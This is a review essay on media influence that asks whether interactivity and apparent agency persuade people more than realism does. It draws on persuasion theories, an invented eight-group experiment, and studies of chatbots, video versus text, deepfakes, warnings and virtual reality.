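# Do interactivity and apparent agency, rather than realism, drive the influence of media on behaviour?

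## What is being compared and how influence is measured

Research on media influence examines how far a text, film, game or computer program changes what people think and do. With each new medium, people worry that it will persuade because it looks and sounds real. Steuer (1992), in *Defining Virtual Reality*, expected more immersive media to widen the scope for manipulating people's beliefs. Today the worry is mostly about deepfakes, AI-made video or audio of people saying things they never said. A rival hypothesis is that a medium influences people more by responding to them and seeming to have a mind behind it than by providing realistic sensory detail. If so, a plain text chat could influence people more than a flawless video.

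The rival hypothesis contains two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that interactivity influences people more than realism does. The second is that apparent agency (roughly, the impression that somebody is there) does too. If people change their minds because a chatbot can address their particular doubts, then interactivity matters, and a program that didn't seem to have a mind would work just as well. If people instead agree to a request because refusing someone feels rude, a recorded appeal from a person might work while a responsive but impersonal tool would not. Psychological theories support both explanations, and only experiments that vary interactivity and apparent agency separately can distinguish between them.

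### Realism, interactivity and apparent agency

Realism is how closely a medium reproduces the sights and sounds of the real thing, so video is more realistic than text. Steuer's nearest term is vividness, the sensory richness of a medium, which has breadth (how many senses the medium reaches) and depth (how much detail each sense gets). A silent film with a sharper picture than a video with sound has more visual depth but less breadth. Steuer deliberately excludes resemblance from vividness because a virtual unicorn can't be compared with a real one. Realism includes resemblance, which makes it an awkward term for imaginary things but a suitable one for discussing concerns about deepfakes.

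Interactivity is the degree to which what a medium does next depends on what the user has just done. A static message, meaning a fixed text, image, recording or video, has none. Steuer similarly defines interactivity as how far users can change the form and content of a medium in real time. Other communication researchers based the concept more on conversation. For Sheizaf Rafaeli, whom Steuer quotes, interactivity depends on whether later messages take up the way earlier messages referred to still earlier ones. *Theoretical Importance of Contingency in Human Computer Interaction* uses a similar idea, contingency, in which a system's output depends on the user's latest input and on the inputs before it. A driving game that reacts to every turn of the wheel is highly interactive in Steuer's sense, though it does not resemble a conversation. A conversational agent (a program that exchanges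 messages with a person in ordinary language) is interactive in both senses if it can return to an objection from four messages earlier.

Apparent agency is the user's impression, correct or not, that someone or something with aims of its own is acting. Part of it is perceived mind, meaning the thoughts, feelings and intentions that the user attributes to the other party. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) had people compare 13 characters, including a frog, a baby, God and a sociable robot, on 18 mental capacities. The ratings fell along two dimensions: experience, which covered capacities such as hunger, fear and joy, and agency, which covered capacities such as planning, self-control and thought. Respondents gave God a great deal of agency and little experience. In *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) called it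 premature to conclude that people think of mental life as having just these two components. Even if the number of dimensions is unsettled, the 2007 study is a reason not to treat perceived mind as a single quantity. A user could see a chatbot as a shrewd planner with no feelings, and a perceived ability to plan may not be as persuasive as perceived feelings, or the reverse.

People can also have the impression that something has agency without believing that it does. Theriault and Young (2014), drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, point out that people can think of a clock or a car as having its own agenda while knowing that it has no brain. This complicates a large body of older research, which varies what people believe about who controls a virtual figure. There, the figure is called an avatar if the user believes a person controls it, and an agent if the user believes a computer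 does. Nowak and Fox (2018), in *Avatars and Computer-Mediated Communication*, use "perceived agency" for this belief alone. Apparent agency is broader, because someone who knows that a figure is a program may still feel that it wants something.

Realism, interactivity and apparent agency can vary separately. A deepfake is realistic but fixed, while a text chatbot is responsive but reproduces no sights or sounds. A thermostat responds to its user, but hardly anyone feels watched by it. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) held that even thermostats "can be said to have beliefs", but he was discussing when it is useful to describe a machine that way, not how people feel about thermostats. Nowak and Fox's example of realism without apparent agency is a highly accurate, lifelike avatar of a fir tree, which other users may not try to talk to.

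These cases also show why everyday comparisons provide little evidence about which variable drives influence. A deepfake of a politician shows a person who plainly wants something, so it is high in apparent agency as well as realism. If it is compared with a chatbot, realism, interactivity and apparent agency all change to some degree.

In writing about games, "agency" can also mean the player's own agency. Murray, in *Hamlet on the Holodeck*, uses the word for the satisfaction of acting meaningfully and seeing the results of one's choices, and adds that "activity alone is not agency". Chess players, for example, act less often than players of a board game of chance but have more agency, because their choices determine the result. This kind of agency comes from interactivity and doesn't require another character. Someone flying a simulator through an empty sky has plenty of it but meets nothing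 that appears to be an agent. If a game changes behaviour, the cause may therefore be the player's sense of having chosen, and the game's characters may have little to do with it.

### What counts as influence

An experiment on persuasion can measure a belief (whether someone thinks a claim is true), an attitude (how much someone favours something), an intention (what someone expects to do) or observed behaviour. A person may learn that a wood is under threat, come to favour protecting it and intend to sign a petition, but never sign it.

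Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured both attitudes and behaviour. Participants in the UK rated their support for a real petition on a seven-point scale before and after talking with an AI model. They could then sign it by opening a separate page, entering a name and an email address, and agreeing to receive updates. Anyone who gave up halfway counted as not having signed. Across the 15 versions of the conversation in the first study, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was only 0.05. An older meta-analysis by Yee, Bailenson and Rickertsen, covering experiments that added a face to a computer interface, also found larger effects on questionnaire and interview answers than on behavioural measures such as task performance and memory. A finding about attitudes is therefore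 weak evidence about behaviour, and the two should be counted separately.

Whatever outcome researchers measure, they need a control group, because some people would have signed anyway. They randomly assign participants to a persuasion group or a control group, and the persuasive effect is the difference between the groups afterwards. For a yes-or-no outcome, they usually give the effect in percentage points. If 10% of the control group and 15% of the persuasion group sign, the effect is 5 points, which is a 50% relative increase. Hackenburg and colleagues found effects on signing of 12.8 points in their first study and 19.7 in their second.

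Attitude scales have no natural unit, so researchers often divide the difference between the groups' averages by the standard deviation, which measures the spread of the scores. If the persuaded group averages 4.5 on a seven-point scale, the control group averages 4.2 and the standard deviation is 1.5, the standardised effect size is 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2. This is Cohen's d; Hedges' g is the same quantity with a correction for small samples. Standardising lets a reader compare results from a seven-point scale with results from a hundred-point one, but it doesn't put attitudes and actions on a common scale. The second study by Hackenburg and colleagues found an effect of 19.7 points on signing a petition and 0.15 standard deviations on support for it, and these figures alone don't show which is the bigger change in a person.

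The size and meaning of a measured effect depend on what the control group does. In the petition studies, the control group also chatted with an AI, but on a neutral topic such as recycling or antibiotics. This separates the effect of the persuasion from the effect of chatting itself, but it cannot show whether chatting persuades people more than reading does. In *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025), a trial with several comparison groups, a chatbot raised people's intention to take a stool test by 12.9 points compared with no message. Only the comparison with a single written message from an AI bears on interactivity, and there the gain was 1.0 point, with a confidence interval from −3.4 to 5.5.

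Researchers must also choose how long after exposure to measure influence. For example, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports persuasive effects that shrank substantially within months and an effect on donations that was no longer detectable at follow-up.

### An invented experiment with eight groups

The cleanest test would vary all three things independently. Imagine a campaign to save a wood, with 8,000 participants in eight equal groups and a control group that sees nothing about the wood. All eight groups get the same 600 words of argument. Half read them, and half hear them over high-quality footage of the wood (realism). Half get the passages in a fixed order, while for the others each question they ask determines which passage comes next, until they have had them all (interactivity). And half learn that an automatic archive is supplying the passages,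 while the rest learn that a campaigner who wants their signature is choosing them (apparent agency). In the control group 10% sign. The invented results for the other groups, in per cent signing, are these:

| | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, archive | 12 | 13 |
| Fixed, campaigner | 14 | 15 |
| Responsive, archive | 15 | 16 |
| Responsive, campaigner | 21 | 22 |

The effect of each variable is the average of the four groups that have it minus the average of the four that don't. This gives 16.5 − 15.5 = 1 point for realism, 18.5 − 13.5 = 5 points for interactivity, and 18 − 14 = 4 points for apparent agency. The main advantage of the design is that every participant contributes to all three estimates.

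Both claims compare one effect with another, so each is tested by the difference between the two effects. The effect of interactivity is 5 − 1 = 4 points larger than that of realism, and the effect of apparent agency is 4 − 1 = 3 points larger. The first difference equals the average of the two responsive text groups (18) minus the average of the two fixed video groups (14), so comparing responsive text with fixed video tests the first claim directly, with apparent agency balanced across the two. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% margin of error on this difference is about 2.3 points either way, so the invented data support the first claim. A clear effect of interactivity and an unclear effect of realism would not have been enough to support it, because two such effects can still be too close to separate.

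The averages don't show that responding adds 3 points when the source is an archive but 7 when it is a campaigner. Interactivity and apparent agency reinforce each other here, so an experimenter who tested only campaigners would attribute to interactivity an effect that partly depends on apparent agency.

Realism and interactivity also have no common unit, a problem that a larger sample can't solve. Going from text to good video is a big step in realism. If the imaginary team had compared slightly blurred video with sharp video instead, realism would have seemed to have little influence, even if it can have a lot. A finding that one matters more than the other therefore applies only to steps of the size tested.

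### Confounds

Suppose a second team skips the eight groups and compares a 200-word text from the campaigner with a long chat in which the campaigner writes 1,400 words, and that every extra 100 words of argument adds half a point in either format. Starting from the 600-word figures in the table, 14 − 2 = 12% of people sign after the short text and 21 + 4 = 25% sign after the long chat. Of the 13-point difference, seven points come from responding and six from the additional words.

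The team cannot work out this split from the two percentages alone. They would see the same 12% and 25% if responding had no effect and each extra 100 words added a little over one percentage point. A third group that reads a fixed text of 1,400 words would distinguish the two cases, because it would reach 18% if the split is as described and 25% if length explains the whole difference. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) raises the same problem, because it compares conversations of up to ten turns with a 200-word message.

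A confound is something that changes along with the variable under test and could explain the result instead. Five confounds recur in this field: length, information, attention, novelty and personalisation. Longer messages usually contain more information, but a persuader can also pad. This is why researchers are interested in claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims that a persuader makes in a conversation. To control for information, Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, put the same five arguments, each with one supporting fact, into an essay, a chatbot and a text-based game. The chatbot and the game signalled when they had covered everything. This design equalises the facts on offer, but not the time people spend on them or the number of words around them.

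Attention is harder to hold constant. It is harder to skim a chat that requires typed replies than a text, so a chat may have more influence simply because people took more of it in. Experiments that pay people to sit through whatever they are given may understate this advantage. They may also overstate the reach of chatbots, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the engagement they paid for may be difficult to scale. Novelty favours whichever format is newest to the participants, such as headsets in one decade and chatbots in another. This effect should fade with use, but a single session cannot show whether it does.

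Personalisation can in principle be separated from interactivity, since a letter can address a reader's age and job without responding to anything. But fitting an argument to what a person has just said is a large part of what responding makes possible, and an experiment that removed it would be testing an unusual chatbot. Whether personalisation counts as a confound depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to worry more about chatbots than about leaflets can leave it in the comparison. To claim that responsiveness itself persuades people, a researcher would need a comparison group whose fixed message already fits the reader.

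## Why people might respond to media as they respond to persons

People readily see purposes in things that look nothing like people. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed students a short film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. In one group of 34, asked only to write down what happened, 33 described living beings, nearly always people (two saw birds), and the other student, who described the film mostly in geometrical terms, eventually called the large triangle "he".

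The experimenters told a second group of 36 to treat the shapes as people. Their answers show how much people agree on the details, though not whether the impression arises unprompted. Thirty-five of them described the large triangle as aggressive, quarrelsome or something similar, and half told a story of two men fighting over a woman. Heider and Simmel traced these judgements to movement. The large triangle probably seemed strong more because it won the fight, hitting the small one more often and driving it back, than because of its size. When a third group watched the film backwards, their stories varied much more.

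A film can't respond to its viewers, so apparent agency arose here without interactivity, and with almost no realism. ELIZA, the first chatbot, added interactivity. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes how the program looked for a keyword in what the user had typed, then applied one rule to take the sentence apart and another to assemble a reply. From "It seems that you hate me", for example, it could pick out the words between "you" and "me" and return "What makes you think I hate you?", without understanding what hating is. People still wanted to be alone with it (IEEE Spectrum, *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*). Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room.

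The triangles and ELIZA show that something can appear to have agency with very little realism. Neither is evidence of persuasion, since nobody measured whether they changed anyone's mind. Theories differ on whether apparent agency makes a medium more influential, and some predict that it reduces influence.

### The media equation and its replication

Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, proposed that people automatically respond to media as they do to real people and places, even when they know the difference. Their explanation is that for nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so people had no need to evolve a mental check against imitations. Disbelief takes effort. Someone watching a horror film can keep repeating that it's only a film, but will then find the plot hard to follow. On this account, simple text should be enough to produce a social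 response, and experience with computers shouldn't remove it. The part of the theory about computers is known as "computers are social actors", or CASA.

To test this idea, Reeves and Nass took findings about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a computer and ran the experiments again. The best-known example concerns politeness. People usually give a kinder answer to someone who asks "How did I do?" than to a third party who asks about that person. In the computer version, 22 experienced users learned twenty facts from a black-and-white machine that displayed only text and buttons. The machine then tested them, marked the test and displayed a message praising its own performance to every user. Half the users rated the machine's performance on that same machine, and the other half did so on another machine across the room.

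Participants who answered on the same machine gave it better ratings on 20 of 22 adjectives. Their answers also varied less, which Reeves and Nass took as a sign that these participants were being less honest. All participants denied being polite to a computer, and none reported thinking of the programmer. In a later version, the computers spoke in a human voice, and the difference between the groups was the same as with text.

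The result with voices suggests that realism matters little. But these experiments measured what people told a computer about itself, and people may say that a tutor did well without believing it. The politeness study is therefore better evidence that people might go along with a machine out of courtesy than that a machine can change their opinions.

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 participants. In the original, published in 1994 with ten students in each group, ratings averaged 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the different one. In the replication, both averages were 5.7. The original difference was about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large. The new one was −0.03, with a margin of error of roughly 0.34, so a small politeness effect may remain, but one far smaller than the original.

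Heyselaar attributes people's social responses to computers to novelty. In the early 1990s even daily users mostly knew computers as machines for word processing and email, so a computer that praised itself was strange. Heyselaar also cites research in which children at first learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching, but lost the advantage after three weeks. If novelty is the cause, social responses to today's chatbots should fade too. It would also count against the evolutionary account, because brains can't have adapted in thirty years.

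But the experiment did not vary novelty, and much else has changed since 1994. Heyselaar suggests that participants used to cloud services may have assumed that the two computers shared their data, and so were polite to both. Both averages are close to that of the original polite group, which fits this idea fairly well, although raw ratings from different decades and countries are hard to compare. Another possible explanation is that the original study greatly overestimated the effect, since ten people per group is a very small sample.

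Researchers disagree about whether people respond to newer machines as they respond to persons. According to *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026), they should respond this way to language models, which are still new and give stronger social cues than desktop computers. But in *One size fits all?* (2026), participants treated robots less considerately than people treat other humans. Shechtman and Horowitz, in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, and Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) had already found that people behave differently when they think they are dealing with a computer. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a revised version of the theory, in which users gradually learn separate habits for dealing with machines. If they do, a chatbot might persuade people even though they don't treat it as a person.

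Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, revise the theory differently, by ranking the cues. They class a face, eye gaze, gesture, a human-sounding voice and a humanlike or animal-like shape as primary cues, each enough to produce a social response. Language and movement are secondary cues, which don't reliably produce one. They also expect responsiveness to be enough on its own, which would explain the social responses to ELIZA. Realism should then matter if it supplies a face or a voice. But giving a chatbot a face raises both its realism and its apparent agency, so if an experiment finds that the face increases persuasion, either could be the cause.

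### The threshold model

Reeves and Nass expected people to respond socially whatever they believed about the machine. James Blascovich and colleagues gave belief a larger role in their model of social influence in virtual reality. *Digital Immersive Virtual Environments and Instructional Computing* (Blascovich and Beall, 2010) presents a later version of that model.

In the model, two factors determine how engaged a user feels with somebody else. The first is how far the user believes that a virtual figure is a real person (an avatar) rather than a mere program (an agent). The second is how convincingly the figure communicates, which Blascovich and Beall call communicative realism. Social influence begins once the feeling of engagement passes a threshold.

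Belief and behaviour can therefore substitute for each other. Suppose that each is scored from 0 to 10 and that influence begins when the scores add up to 10. (These numbers are invented, as the model is only a diagram.) If the user is sure that a person controls the figure, belief might score 9, so a crude figure that moves an arm is enough. If the user knows that a program controls it, belief might score 1, so the figure must behave almost perfectly.

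The threshold also depends on the situation. When an encounter matters to the user's goals, a program has to behave very realistically to have any influence, but in small talk much less realism is enough. Reflexes don't depend on believing that a person is in control. People flinch about as much at a virtual punch from a program as at one from a person, and they keep their distance from virtual figures they know are programs.

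Communicative realism mostly concerns behaviour, so it differs from realism as defined earlier. Blascovich and Beall rank movement first, citing Heider and Simmel's film as proof that very crude movement can be enough. They rank body shape second, since a figure can't wave without an arm, and photographic detail last, since it only shows who the figure is. Lombard and Xu's ranking is nearly the reverse, with faces among the strong cues and movement among the weak ones.

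According to the media equation, learning that a person rather than a program is in control should change a user's response little, but according to the threshold model it should increase influence on deliberate choices, unless the program already behaves almost like a person. Experiments that compare avatars with agents can test these predictions. Nothing moves in a text chat, so applying the threshold model there requires assuming that apt, well-timed replies count as communicative realism. If they do, a fluent language model could pass the threshold even with users who know it is a program.

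The model is hard to refute, however. Blascovich and Beall acknowledge that communicative realism cannot be measured directly, and they don't say where the threshold lies. If a lifelike program fails to influence anyone, a defender can reply that it wasn't lifelike enough.

### Involvement, argument and suspicion

Interactivity could also increase a medium's influence without making it seem like a person. S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher who co-wrote *Theoretical Importance of Contingency in Human Computer Interaction*, distinguishes two ways this might happen. First, interactive features can act as a cue, so a website with a chat box seems open and responsive even to visitors who never type in it. Second, an actual exchange involves people because each reply depends on what they have just said, so they pay more attention to the content and think about it more.

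The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model of persuasion in the 1980s. "Elaboration" is the effort of thinking a message through. According to the model, people who are willing and able to make that effort take the central route, on which strong arguments persuade them and weak ones put them off, so more thought doesn't always mean more persuasion. People who are distracted or uninterested take the peripheral route and rely on simple cues, such as whether the speaker seems to be an expert.

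Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman tested this in 1981 by presenting students with arguments for a compulsory final exam. The quality of the arguments had more effect on students who believed the exam might begin the following year, while the expertise of the source had more effect on those who believed it was ten years off.

In this model, polished video is mainly a cue for people who aren't thinking hard. Interactivity should make people think more, which should make strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so. Perceived mind could have either effect, because people may listen more closely to a source that seems intelligent or accept what it says with less thought. An experiment that uses only strong arguments can't separate these possibilities, because deeper thought and a favourable cue would both increase persuasion. The difference may matter for behaviour, because attitudes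 formed by the central route are supposed to last longer and predict behaviour better.

Perceived mind may also put people on their guard. In 1994 the consumer researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright introduced the idea of persuasion knowledge, which is what people learn over their lives about how persuaders operate. When people recognise an attempt to persuade them, they use this knowledge to decide how to respond, often by resisting. Since a persuader has to want something, this theory gives a reason to expect less influence from a medium with more apparent agency. In the invented experiment on saving a wood, the campaigner won more signatures than the archive, but persuasion knowledge could reverse that result because readers can see what a campaigner wants. A program that seems to have no stake may meet less resistance, particularly from people who hold what Sundar calls the machine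 heuristic, the assumption that machines are more objective than humans. But people who recognise an attempt to persuade them may still decide that the appeal is fair and not resist it.

Discomfort could also reduce influence. The uncanny valley is the hypothesis that people like things more as they become more humanlike, until they are almost human, when people find them creepy. Nowak and Fox cite research in which participants liked and trusted virtual figures less when they looked too human. They also describe an "uncanny valley of the mind", in which people react badly to a program that seems to make decisions by itself. Another explanation is that people expect intelligent, well-judged responses from a figure that looks human, and it may not give them. Lombard and Xu point out that eeriness is itself a strong social response. A machine can evidently be less persuasive because it seems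 so much like a person.

### Vividness, presence and absorption

The remaining theories give more support to the worry that media persuade by seeming real. The simplest is that vivid material holds attention and is easy to remember. But vivid detail can also distract people from the argument, so even this theory doesn't clearly predict that video will persuade people more than text. Testing this requires experiments that present the same message in both forms.

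Presence is the sense of being in the place that a medium depicts, or of being with the people in it, without noticing the medium. Someone who feels present at a flood may react more as if they were living through it than as if they were being told about it. Realism is one source of presence, but Steuer treated vividness and interactivity as joint causes. If a virtual reality headset changes someone's behaviour, the cause may be that the scene responds to every turn of the head, and picture quality may matter little.

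People can also become absorbed in a printed story, which the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock called "transportation". In 2000, they found that more absorbed readers noticed fewer false notes in a story and held beliefs closer to those it implied. Labelling the story as fact or fiction made little difference. Green and Brock mostly measured absorption rather than controlling it, so readers who already leaned towards the story's view may have become more absorbed because of that. If absorption persuades people, interactivity could make a story less persuasive, because having to choose or reply may break their absorption.

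Several of these theories are about social responses or attention more than persuasion, so some of the predictions below are inferences from them. "More" and "less" refer to persuasion.

| Theory | More realism | More interactivity | More perceived mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media equation (original) | Little change, as plain text is enough | More, as taking turns is a social cue | Little change, as the response is automatic |
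| Media equation (Lombard and Xu) | More, if it adds a face or voice | More | More |
| Threshold model | Little change from picture quality | More, if replies seem human | More, especially when behaviour is crude |
| Sundar's account of interactivity | No clear prediction | More, if the content is good | Not needed |
| Elaboration likelihood model | More among inattentive people | More with strong arguments, less with weak ones | Depends on whether it prompts thought or replaces it |
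| Persuasion knowledge | No clear prediction | Less, if tailored replies look like a sales tactic | Less, if the mind seems to want something |
| Uncanny valley | More at first, less close to human | No clear prediction | Less, if a machine seems to decide for itself |
| Vividness | More, unless it distracts | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Presence | More | More | More, if it gives a sense of company |
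| Absorption in a story | More, if it draws people in | Less, if it interrupts the story | More for a character, less for an author with a visible agenda |

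## Experiments that change the realism of a message

Researchers can test whether realism persuades by presenting the same words in more and less realistic forms, such as a recorded video and its transcript. Neither responds to its audience, so interactivity is held constant. Apparent agency changes little as long as both name the same speaker, although seeing a face may make people more aware of the speaker's mind.

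### Videos and their transcripts

*The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) reports two survey experiments with 7,609 Americans. The first, with 4,266 people, used 48 professionally made political advertisements on subjects such as climate change and the minimum wage. The second, with 3,343 people, used 24 popular YouTube clips about Covid-19, some of them not political (one demonstrated handwashing). Participants received up to four messages each. For each message, the researchers randomly assigned them to watch the video, read a transcript or receive nothing. The transcript gave every word of the soundtrack and described the important images, so viewers and readers had nearly the same information.

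The researchers measured whether people believed an event had happened separately from whether it persuaded them. After a clip of Senator Bernie Sanders calling for free public college, for example, participants rated how sure they were that he had really said this, and then how much they agreed. David Rand, one of the researchers, used a stain remover advertisement to explain the difference to MIT News in *Is watching believing?*. Whether viewers think the stain really came out is a separate question from whether they want to buy the product.

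The results, in standard deviations, were as follows:

| Outcome | Comparison | Political advertisements | Covid-19 clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened | Video minus transcript | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the message | Video minus transcript | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Agreement with the message | Transcript minus nothing | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Willingness to share it | Video minus transcript | 0.08 | 0.08 |
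| Interest in learning more | Video minus transcript | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.26 moves an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, and an effect of 0.08 moves them to about the 53rd. The samples were large enough to make the gap between belief and agreement fairly certain, since the margins of error rule out an effect on agreement above 0.16 or an effect on belief below 0.23. The gap also held for individual messages. Even the clip with the largest estimated advantage on agreement had a smaller one than the clip with the smallest advantage on belief. (The statistical model pulls the estimates for single clips towards the average, which makes so neat a separation easier to get.)

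The elaboration likelihood model implies that polished video should mainly sway people who aren't thinking hard. Wittenberg and colleagues found no consistent differences in video's effect by age, party, political knowledge or cognitive reflection (the tendency to question one's first answer). But they had excluded everyone who failed a check that they could watch and listen to a short clip, so the least attentive people were missing.

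The word "minimal" in the paper's title is fair in absolute terms, but the transcripts weren't very persuasive either. Adding the two rows on agreement gives the full effect of a video compared with no message, which is 0.15 for the advertisements and 0.25 for the Covid-19 clips. The transcripts alone had effects of 0.07 and 0.14. Video therefore roughly doubled the effect of the same words, and a reader could reasonably call that a large relative advantage. But a transcript with descriptions of the pictures is dull to read. Wittenberg and colleagues suspect that a proper article would have done better, which would make the true advantage of video smaller. They didn't measure behaviour, and their closest measure was stated willingness to share.

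Wittenberg's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Is the Medium Still the Message?*, includes this work and covers eight survey experiments with over 20,000 people and more than 150 messages. In one of them, more than 2,000 people answered questions twice, several days apart. Zimmerman (2023) reports in *Analyzing pathways to persuasion* that video and text changed opinions about equally at both times, and that both effects wore off slightly. Video's small advantage on attitudes therefore did not clearly reappear, although a sample of this size might miss a difference of 0.08. Video's weakness as a persuader seems to extend to many messages and to last for at least a few days. In health communication, video may even do worse than text. *Examining the Persuasive Effects of Health Communication in Short Videos*, a systematic review, cites earlier findings that video had smaller effects, perhaps because readers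 have to imagine the scene for themselves.

### Deepfakes compared with audio and text

The clips in these experiments were genuine, whereas the worry about deepfakes is that they show events that never happened. The 54 experts surveyed in *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026) gave video deepfakes the highest overall threat rating.

Barari, Lucas and Munger, in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, tested whether a fake scandal is more convincing as video than as audio or text. They worked with technology companies and a professional actor to make a deepfake about an invented scandal involving Elizabeth Warren, a candidate in the 2020 Democratic presidential primary. Participants scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed that contained the scandal in one of the three formats, alongside real news. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive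 than other fake news, research finds*, a news report from Lucas's university, gives the results. The video deceived 42% of the people who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%. The video lowered opinions of Warren slightly more than the audio and text did, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The video also did no more damage than an ordinary attack advertisement.

The paper appeared in 2025, but the experiment dates from autumn 2020, and fakes have improved greatly since then. The same participants, drawn from a sample of 5,724, also had to pick out deepfakes among news clips. 89% spotted a fake clip of Donald Trump resigning before the election, but only 21% spotted one of Hillary Clinton making a mild point about a tax plan. Better image quality may therefore do little to make an implausible story convincing. It might help a plausible one more, though the Clinton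 fake already fooled most people.

Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025), in *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, had a first-year undergraduate make deepfakes of two Irish politicians with easily available online tools, and compared them with audio and text versions in a sample of 443. Hedrih (2025), in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, reports that 6% of participants said they remembered the invented event after reading the text, compared with 14% after audio or video and 25% after a better-quality video made with a paid service. This is some of the strongest experimental evidence that realism matters, and it concerns memory of whether something happened.

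The effects on voting were much less orderly. The deepfakes of Mary Lou McDonald, the opposition leader, had no effect on whether people would vote for her. The better-quality video of Simon Harris, a government minister, reduced willingness to vote for him by 23%, but the audio reduced it by 31%. (The paper's abstract reports a reduction of up to 20%.) If realism were driving these changes, a voice alone shouldn't have a larger effect than a voice with a moving face. But with 443 people spread over several formats, chance could produce differences like these.

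Video also doesn't reliably create more false memories than text. In 2023, Murphy and colleagues showed people deepfake clips from film remakes that don't exist. Lero, an Irish software research centre, reports in *Deepfake videos prompt false memories of films in half of participants* that simple written descriptions produced similar rates of false memory.

People can also change their opinion of a politician because of a video they don't believe. In *Beyond Credibility*, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler showed 802 people a deepfake, a crudely edited video or genuine footage with a false description. Participants rated the deepfake low in credibility, yet it misled them and worsened their view of the politician. An experiment in the United States and the Netherlands, described in PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, had a similar result. Seeing the video twice did more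 harm to the politician's reputation among Americans without making the claims more believable. Fact-checks reduced belief in the footage but did not undo the harm to reputations, though most of this harm faded within a week.

So a message's effect on attitudes need not match how much people believe it. Wittenberg and colleagues found a gain in belief with little change in attitudes, while these deepfakes changed attitudes although belief in them was low. However, Weikmann's team compared three kinds of video, so their experiment cannot show that a written smear would have done less harm.

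### Whether warnings remove the influence

If realism persuades by making people think that something happened, telling them that the footage is fake should remove most of its influence. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this, with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the second, a face-swapped actor played a local official who admits in a bar to taking a bribe. Without a warning, 32 of 37 viewers (86%) concluded from the video that the official was guilty. Among viewers who were given a general reminder that deepfakes exist, 25 of 40 (63%) did so, as did 16 of 34 (47%) who were warned that this video was a deepfake.

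A control group watched genuine footage of the same bar scene, with the noise of a slot machine covering the incriminating words. Only 5 of 48 (10%) judged the official guilty because of the video, so seeing the real scene had little effect without hearing the confession.

Across the three experiments, between 45% and 54% of participants who had received a warning and agreed that the video was fake still relied on it to judge guilt. Some viewers may have ignored the warning, but that can't fully explain the video's influence. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that, because the official was fictional, participants might have treated the confession as part of the plot, much as a cinema audience accepts that a character committed the crime on screen.

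Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, repeated the basic finding in two much larger experiments, each with 1,250 people. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run accident, and most then watched an AI-generated witness accuse a politician of being the driver. A specific warning reduced the influence of the accusation but did not remove it. In the second experiment, some participants heard that the witness was a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. Combined with the warning, this information cut the effect by only about half, compared with an unflagged video of a respected doctor.

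Neither team compared the video with a written accusation. This is a serious omission, because people also keep relying on written claims after a clear correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Spearing and colleagues suggest that a correction leaves a gap in people's account of events, which they fill with the discredited claim when they have nothing better. On that explanation, viewers kept blaming the politician because nobody had suggested another driver, and the realism of the video might have contributed nothing.

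One result does concern realism. British participants trusted the witness more when the synthetic voice had an Indian accent than a British one, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted from studies of accent prejudice. They suggest that listeners were better at noticing flaws in a familiar accent. If so, imperfect realism makes a fake less persuasive, and better voice synthesis would make it more persuasive. There is tentative evidence for this explanation. Among people who received no warning, those who suspected a fake gave lower ratings of guilt, and this link was stronger for the British accent.

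A warning doesn't necessarily help people see the flaws for themselves, either. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* concludes that the effect of labels may depend on whether people trust whoever issues them.

### Virtual reality compared with flat video and text

A virtual reality headset adds much more realism than a sharper picture does. Enthusiasts have called it the ultimate empathy machine, reasoning that someone who feels present in a refugee camp will care more about the people there. But a headset also adds interactivity, because the view changes as the wearer's head moves.

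Several experiments avoid much of this problem by showing the same 360° film in a headset and on a flat screen, where viewers can usually drag the picture round with a mouse. The review *Virtual Reality and Empathy Enhancement* describes five such comparisons, and in four of them the headset made little difference to empathy. In one of the four, Sundar and colleagues used two *New York Times* stories, and participants felt more empathy for the characters after watching either version of the film than after reading the text. Archer and Finger found the same pattern. In the fifth comparison, however, Schutte and Stilinović found that a film about a refugee produced more empathy in a headset.

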